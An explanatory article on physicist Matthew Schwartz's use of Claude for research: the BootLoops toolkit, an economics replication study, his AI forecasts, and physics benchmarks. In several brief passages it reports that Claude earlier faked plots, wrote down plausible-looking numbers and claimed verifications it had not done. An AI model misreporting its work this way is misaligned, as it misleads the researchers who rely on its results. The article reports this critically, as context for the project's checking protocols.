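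A coin toss shows how such a connection can arise. Suppose a coin gives a particular sequence of eight heads and two tails. If the coin is fair, the probability of that sequence is 1/1024. If it has an unknown bias x, with every value equally likely beforehand, the probability is

∫₀¹ x⁸(1−x)² dx = 1/495

The evidence therefore favours a biased coin by about two to one. The expression inside the integral is a product of polynomials raised to powers, and physicists can write Feynman integrals in the same form, so methods for Feynman integrals also work on harder versions of the coin problem, such as using DNA to decide which family tree best fits four species.

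*BootLoops* (Schwartz, 2026) presents the toolkit that grew out of this idea. Claude plans each calculation, runs the programs and writes new ones where necessary, but the programs compute every number and symbol. Schwartz says that "no result rests on the model's judgment". This rules out the easiest kind of cheating from the first project, in which Claude could write down a number that looked right.

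Some trust in Claude's work is still necessary, because Claude wrote most of the programs, including about a hundred for Feynman integrals alone. A bug could make a program skip some cases and then report that it had covered them all. Schwartz's protocols therefore call for planting known answers in the data to see whether the programs find them.

Some of the programs also track their own rounding errors. One of his examples is a sequence that starts with 2 and −4 and continues with

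xₙ₊₁ = 111 − 1130/xₙ + 3000/(xₙxₙ₋₁)

The correct value of x₁₀₀ is about 6.00000002, but ordinary computer arithmetic gives 100, with no warning. The BootLoops version calculates a guaranteed error range and adds digits until it can certify the answer. If it can't, it reports which test failed.

### Thirty Feynman integrals

The toolkit's main method for Feynman integrals starts by finding every point where the integral could blow up. This limits the functions that can appear in the answer, usually leaving 100 to 1,000 unknown coefficients. The programs then calculate the integral numerically to very high precision and search for exact coefficients that reproduce the result. For example, such a search can identify 1.644934… as π²/6.

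Schwartz accepts a formula only if it agrees with a separate numerical calculation to at least 30 digits, at points that were not used to find it. Formulas for thirty integrals passed this test. Fifteen of the integrals were already in the literature, and their formulas all match the published ones, which he used only for the final comparison. He found no earlier calculation of the other fifteen.

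Agreement to 30 digits practically rules out coincidence, but not an error common to both calculations. The values used to find a formula and the values used to test it often come from the same numerical technique, though they go through separate preparatory steps. Claude also rebuilt part of the program that implements this technique. The fifteen published results are therefore an important outside check on the method. Schwartz describes the evidence as numerical and doesn't call it a proof.

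One result, about the Watson integral, does come with a proof. The integral describes a random walk on a cubic lattice. In 1939 G. N. Watson solved the case where the walker moves at the same rate along all three axes, but nobody knew whether a similar formula existed for three different rates. The known formulas are products of two functions called complete elliptic integrals. Any such product satisfies a differential equation of order four or less, but the programs showed that the general Watson integral satisfies none below order five, so it can't have a formula of this kind. Mathematicians can check the key identity by differentiation, without a language model.

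### A forest in Panama

Schwartz also prompted Claude to look for uses of the toolkit outside physics, and one search led to the ecology of tropical forests. The ecologist Stephen Hubbell had proposed that chance alone could explain the changing mix of tree species in a forest. His neutral theory ignores all differences between species and treats birth, death and migration as random. In 2005 Rampal Etienne published an equation for testing the theory against tree counts, but it required too much computation to use at scale. Ecologists usually approximated the answer with random simulations, and they had other ways to test the theory.

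Claude applied the toolkit to census data from Barro Colorado Island in Panama. Drawing on Schwartz's account, Zinner (2026) reports in *The Grind Makes the Scientist* that the result indicated the mix of species there changes 4.5 times faster than neutral theory allows. If that is right, chance alone can't explain the change, though the figure doesn't show what else is causing it. The BootLoops paper mentions the ecological method but doesn't give this result.

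At first, the connections Claude found to ecology and other fields were often technically correct but scientifically unremarkable. Programs can check a number to hundreds of digits, but not whether it is useful to ecologists. Schwartz therefore asked specialists which questions mattered in their fields, and the paper thanks the ecologist James O'Dwyer, among others, for advice and collaboration. This fits his view after the first project that language models still lack taste, his word for the ability to judge which research is worth pursuing.

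The BootLoops paper cites seventeen companion papers, posted on the project's website, on subjects including string theory, Medicare's star ratings and the Voynich manuscript. Schwartz wrote six of them with specialists in the relevant fields.

### Checking thousands of economics papers

In the economics study, a language model did the checking, and on a much larger scale. Leading economics journals require authors to publish replication packages, the data and code behind their results. For *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had a language model rerun 4,452 of these packages from five journals. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices, about 78% of the total.

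A flag means that the workflow found a mismatch with the published findings somewhere in an article or its appendix, not that the article is wrong. The 78% figure doesn't show how large the mismatches are or whether they affect the main conclusions. Some flags could also come from errors in how the workflow interpreted the original code. Schwartz and colleagues say they reran the published results partly to test that interpretation. They were still refining the workflow in September 2026, and their calculations for appendices were less complete than those for the articles.

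They also tested how much the findings depend on small amounts of data. In 963 of 1,908 articles, removing a single unit of data changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. But an article can report many estimates, and the one that changed may not be central to its argument.

The improvements to the code are easier to judge, because anyone with both versions can time them and compare the answers. In 496 articles, the workflow made a calculation more than ten times faster, with similar or better accuracy. It also proposed extensions to the analysis in 923 articles. Economists would need to judge whether those are worth pursuing, much as the forest calculation needed an ecologist.

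### Anthropic's involvement

Anthropic published Schwartz's accounts of both Claude projects on its website and funded BootLoops. It also employed him as a contractor for the economics study. The BootLoops and economics papers disclose these arrangements and state that Anthropic does not endorse the results.

Anthropic benefits from evidence that Claude can do science, and these accounts come from a researcher it has paid. But *Vibe physics*, published on Anthropic's own site, describes Claude's faked plots and false verifications in detail, which makes it more credible than a simple success story would be.

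Anthropic's involvement matters least for results that others can check. BootLoops is open source and works with other companies' models, so physicists can test its formulas without Claude or Schwartz. Claims about time saved are harder to check, because they depend on his estimate of how long he would have needed without Claude. An independent test would compare several physicists working on similar problems, some with Claude and some without, and count failures as well as finished papers.

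## Will AI surpass human physicists, and when?

Schwartz expects machines to overtake people at theoretical physics soon. He argues that machine capacity grows exponentially while human brains barely change, and that humans are only the smartest things to have evolved on Earth so far. Chua (2026), in *Is ‘vibe physics’ the future?*, reports that Schwartz suggested to early-career physicists in Denver in March 2026 that people may be incapable of understanding a theory of everything, much as cats will never understand chess.

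He has put dates on this view several times:

| Made in | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Language models reach the human level "within a few years" and then pass it | By 2030 |
| March 2026 | Language models work at the level of a PhD or postdoc | March 2027 |
| March 2026 | Language models surpass human intelligence | 2031 |
| March 2026 | AI may learn to ask good questions | By 2036 |
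| March 2026 | AI outperforms people in every domain | About 2036 |

In Denver, as in 2022, he used a model's number of parameters as a stand-in for its intelligence, so the 2022 and 2031 forecasts depend on how fast that number grows.

### Ten times a year

In the 2022 essay, Schwartz cites the physicist Freeman Dyson's observation that evolution takes about a million years to produce a species and 100 million to produce a genus. Evolution from slime to humans took less than ten billion years. Schwartz adds that after 10²⁰ years the difference between people and protozoa would be negligible, so it is hard to see our species as special.

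He then compares parameters with synapses, the connections between brain cells. A honeybee has about a billion synapses, a cat 10 trillion and a human 100 trillion. Google's PaLM had 540 billion parameters in 2022, up from about 100 million in similar models a few years earlier. By what he calls a crude estimate, models were growing tenfold a year, whereas our ancestors' brains took ten million years to triple in size.

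At that rate, the time for a model the size of PaLM to catch up with the brain is

log₁₀(100 trillion ÷ 540 billion) = log₁₀(185) ≈ 2.3 years

PaLM came out in April 2022, so the crossing should have happened in the summer of 2024. By late October 2026, the largest models should have had about 17 quadrillion parameters.

No model has appeared with close to the 17 quadrillion parameters the extrapolation requires. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the French company Mistral had released the weights of Large 4, which has about a trillion parameters. That is less than twice as many as PaLM has, and about 17,000 times too few. The companies with the strongest models generally keep their parameter counts secret, and some may be well above a trillion. But 17 quadrillion parameters would take up 17 million gigabytes at one byte each.

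Computing power has probably also grown too slowly to support Schwartz's statement in Denver that the machines were "still growing by roughly 10 times each year". The computation needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters times the amount of training data, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs at least ten times as much computation, unless it is trained on less data. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models was growing four to five times a year.

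Golubeva had objected to the comparison from the start. She doubted that a parameter and a synapse are equivalent units, and recalled research that likened one synapse to an entire multi-layer network. But if a synapse were equivalent to a thousand parameters, tenfold annual growth would make up the difference in only three more years. Her objection is more serious if there is no fixed conversion between the two, because then the point where their numbers cross is meaningless.

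Schwartz's own example suggests that comparing a model's parameter count with an animal's synapse count means very little. PaLM had about a twentieth as many parameters as a cat has synapses, yet a version of it was already answering college-level science questions, which no cat can do.

Golubeva also argued that progress depends on the quantity and quality of training data, and that Schwartz raised the shortage of advanced scientific text without resolving it. He did briefly suggest that machines could generate their own data, as AlphaGo did by playing Go against itself. That works best when a program can check the result, such as who won a game of Go or whether a proposed formula matches a numerical calculation. Nobody can score a new research direction as quickly.

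### Can the forecast survive without the measure?

Model size turned out to be a bad guide to ability, but that doesn't mean ability stopped growing. Developers can also improve a model with better data and training methods, and by letting it use more computation while it works on a problem.

Other measures of progress are more direct. Pattison reports that at the Harvard panel in April 2026, the engineering dean David Parkes said AI capabilities were doubling every seven months, which is growth of a little over threefold a year. The pace has since increased. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and tracks the length of task that models complete with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026) put the doubling time for that length at about 3.6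 months. This is about tenfold a year, which is also the rate Schwartz had claimed for parameters.

METR's tasks mostly involve software, and the best public models could handle tasks of up to about 27 hours. A four-month physics project takes roughly 640 working hours, about 24 times as long. If the same trend applied to physics, models would be able to handle such a project in around 1.4 years, or by spring 2028. This rough calculation is a better basis for a forecast than counting synapses because it starts from what models can do, but it has no obvious point at which a machine becomes more intelligent than a person.

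Schwartz's forecast for March 2027 is based instead on comparing models with graduate students. In *Vibe physics*, he judged that models reached the level of a first-year graduate student around August 2025, when GPT-5 could handle the coursework for basically any course at Harvard. He put Claude at the second-year level that December. At a rate of one student year every four months, the 15 months to March 2027 would add almost four more years, bringing models to about the end of a PhD. He called this "blunt extrapolation", and it relies on two data points, both his own judgments.

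The steps may also be unequal, because research after the second year is more open-ended and sometimes involves realising that the original question was wrong. Schwartz was more careful about trend lines in *Claude-shaped science* (October 2026). He wrote that trend lines make it easy to speak confidently about AI revolutionising science, but that academics who try to use the models in their own work often feel a disconnect.

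### Ten thousand Einsteins

Schwartz forecasts that AI will first make human physicists much more capable and later do physics without them.

He calls the first "10,000 Einsteins", which was also the title of a public talk he gave in Aspen in 2025, according to the physicist Douglas Natelson's blog post *AI and the practice of theoretical physics* (2026). In the Denver version, Schwartz imagined physicists' talent as a bell curve. If AI shifts the whole curve upward, he said, a century could produce 10,000 Einsteins instead of one.

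The bell curve makes this less absurd than it sounds, because a modest shift in the average greatly increases the number of people beyond a distant threshold. Suppose a million people work in physics over a century and only one, about 4.75 standard deviations above the average, is an Einstein. For 10,000 to reach that level, AI would have to raise everyone by about 2.4 standard deviations, putting the average physicist ahead of 99% of today's. That is still an enormous improvement, and the calculation assumes that AI helps everyone equally with everything that made Einstein exceptional. The 10,000 would also have to share the same telescopes and accelerators.

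AI is already raising the average level of some skills. *Agentic AI for QCD perturbation theory* (2026) describes how AI agents completed calculations that physicists need to simulate the strong nuclear force on a grid. Once an agent had instructions for one calculation, it could do similar ones in hours. The researchers concluded that such calculations are now "very accessible" to the average practitioner in their field.

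Schwartz's own toolkit, BootLoops, also belongs to the nearer future. In his paper on it, he says it is for a language model working under human supervision, unlike systems built for autonomous science. He describes the aim as filling in the "convex hull" of existing science. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all, so the metaphor means combining what people already know without extending its outer boundary.

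That sounds more modest than producing Einsteins, although combining fields can lead to major advances. Einstein built general relativity with a geometry that mathematicians had developed decades earlier. But he also needed a new physical idea, that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, which nobody could have found by matching methods to problems.

### Taste and good questions

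Schwartz thinks the main weakness of current models is a lack of taste, not creativity. In *Vibe physics* he calls them "profoundly creative", a claim Natelson found provocative. He thinks models have plenty of ideas but can't tell which are worth pursuing until they try them. He expects taste to matter more as technical skill becomes easy to obtain.

Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, who spoke after Schwartz in Denver in a personal capacity, disagreed with him about creativity. According to Chua, Ginsberg said that language models give the consensus answer to hard questions, while physicists do their best work when they depart from the consensus. He called asking questions "the essence of being a good physicist" and said that this was still entirely a human domain.

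Ginsberg's claim that AI cannot give non-consensus answers now looks wrong. Chang (2026), in a *New York Times* article that appeared in Russian as *The field where AI is powerless*, reports that a mathematician at Anthropic and a Claude agent proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the greatest unsolved problem in mathematics. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859, so repeating the consensus could not have produced a proof. However, Bernhard Riemann posed the question, so Ginsberg's point about asking good questions still stands.

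He and Schwartz each predicted that AI may learn to do that within the next decade. Neither explained in detail how it would happen, and taste is hard to train because a physicist may need years to find out whether a direction was good. Developers could try to teach a model from the historical record, by asking it which ideas from 1990 would turn out to matter, but the record contains only the directions people chose to follow.

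What counts as a good question is also somewhat unclear. Chua notes that the speakers seemed to mean questions that humans find interesting. If so, a machine could learn this taste by studying people, who would still set the standard. A machine that pursued questions of interest only to other machines would have poor taste by this definition, even if its physics were excellent.

### Fifty unpublished problems

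*TheoPhysEval* (2026) gave physicists a much better idea of what AI can do when someone else supplies the question. For this benchmark, Suvrat Raju, of the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru, and Praneeth Netrapalli of Google DeepMind collected 50 research problems whose solutions had never been published, so that no model could have memorised the answers. Each problem would take an expert about a day. The benchmark gives agents the full range of tools they would have in real work, which most others don't, and it keeps problems even if agents can solve them.

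Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that leading models solved about 60% of the problems in September, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% once the set was complete. Raju and Netrapalli then gave Astra the experts' solutions to the problems it had apparently got wrong. Its replies attributed the errors to the experts. Raju and Netrapalli checked and agreed in all but one case, which brought the final score to 49 out of 50. Each correct answer took a single human prompt and cost less than $3 on average.

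Astra made fewer mistakes on these problems than the physicists who wrote them. One of those physicists, Andreas Karch, now gives it one of his old papers every day to check for errors, and it nearly always points something out. Raju told Kagan-Kans that he wouldn't make a second version, because AI had reached the limit of the well-defined calculations that people can do.

A longer calculation gave a similar result. Matt von Hippel, a former theoretical physicist who now writes about science, says in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026) that he wanted to see a model succeed at something he knew was hard from trying similar work himself. In August 2026 he challenged AI companies to solve open problems in his old field. One was to calculate a scattering amplitude for six particles to nine loops, in a simplified relative of the theory of the strong force. Each loop adds a correction and makes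 the calculation much larger. A group around Lance Dixon, of SLAC and Stanford, had gone from three loops in 2011 to eight in 2023.

Anthropic's physicists gave Claude one sentence describing the problem and afterwards asked only for progress reports. According to the Chinese article *Claude completes a nine-loop scattering amplitude in just days* (Zhang, 2026), Claude used Dixon's "bootstrap" method, which starts with a large set of candidate functions and eliminates those that violate physical requirements. Claude did the calculation in two independent ways, each costing $1,000 to $2,000. The two calculations agreed on more than 100,000 non-zero coefficients, and Dixon independently verified the result.

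Von Hippel, whom Anthropic paid for his article about the result, also assessed it on his own blog. In *It Got to My Field* (2026), he points out that physicists had refined the recipe over several papers, and that another group got most of the answer at around the same time with much less help from AI. He thinks the result shows a lot about what a theorist with $1,000 to spare can now do, but little about whether AI can make field-defining breakthroughs.

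### Open-ended research

Agents are less successful when they have to carry out a whole project. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) consists of 56 tasks that 42 physicists created from their own research. An agent has to review the literature, plan the work, do it and write a paper, and it passes only if the results are correct and the paper meets the experts' essential requirements. The best of 26 configurations passed 46 of 168 runs, or 27%.

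The physicists who examined the failures found that insufficient rigour and limited expert intuition were bigger problems than gaps in knowledge or errors in carrying out the work. This partly supports Schwartz, since expert intuition is close to what he means by taste. But rigour is a separate problem, which he had encountered when Claude claimed to have verified things it hadn't. The benchmark also doesn't test the hardest part of taste, choosing what to work on, because the physicists chose the topics.

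So Schwartz's forecast for March 2027 has already come true in one sense, because few postdocs could match Astra on day-long calculations in so many areas of physics. But a good postdoc is also supposed to turn a vague idea into a reliable paper, and the best agents still fail at that most of the time.

Physics also differs from mathematics in that its theories must match nature, which affects the later forecasts. Chang reports that Marcela Carena, who directs the Perimeter Institute in Canada, told the *New York Times* that a theory can be perfectly consistent and still not be the one that describes nature. A machine far more intelligent than any physicist could list the consistent theories of quantum gravity sooner than we could, but it might still have to wait for an experiment to show which is right. Kagan-Kans also notes that the biggest questions in physics are so open that it is unclear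 how quickly AI can help with them.

### What should students do?

Schwartz largely agrees about experiments. In *Vibe physics*, he tells students interested in science to consider experimental fields, because "no amount of compute" can reveal what is in a human cell without measurements. He thinks people will be needed for this work for the foreseeable future. Much of it involves tasks such as tightening a bolt by feel inside a vacuum chamber, and a robot hand that could do the same would be very hard and expensive to build.

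Schwartz advises students in every field to take language models seriously and learn what they do well and badly, instead of giving up the first time one hallucinates. He recommends paying for a $20 monthly subscription. Natelson points out that the company that published this advice on its website sells such subscriptions.

Schwartz expects that in about ten years AI will outperform people at everything. He can imagine theoretical physics then becoming like music theory or French literature, a subject for people who enjoy thinking in a particular way. He finds it ironic that science and engineering have been displacing the humanities for 30 years, when the humanities may be all that survives.

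Natelson isn't ready to accept that. He replies that university research also exists to educate people, and that we can't yet stop worrying about training experts. A student who starts a six-year PhD in 2026 will finish in 2032, a year after Schwartz expects machines to surpass human intelligence. But if Schwartz is wrong by a couple of decades, physics will need that student to check the machines' work.

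Pattison reports that Schwartz's colleagues on the Harvard panel were divided. Rodrigo Córdova Rosado, an astrophysicist, feared that universities might teach "a generation to never learn how to think". Michael Brenner expected standards to rise, so that students could no longer earn a PhD for a dull project that a machine would finish faster. Douglas Finkbeiner thought science might need more people, because every answer raises several new questions.

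When Schwartz told the same audience that he had been going around saying "The sky is falling!", he was referring to how quickly scientific work is changing. Neither the 2022 essay nor *Vibe physics* sets out a view on whether advanced AI is dangerous or whether people could control it. The closest he comes is a joke in *Vibe physics* that AI "will certainly be bossing us around" in the laboratory. He is more definite about responsibility for published work, writing that it would be bad for science if people put out "AI slop" and then blamed the model for its errors.
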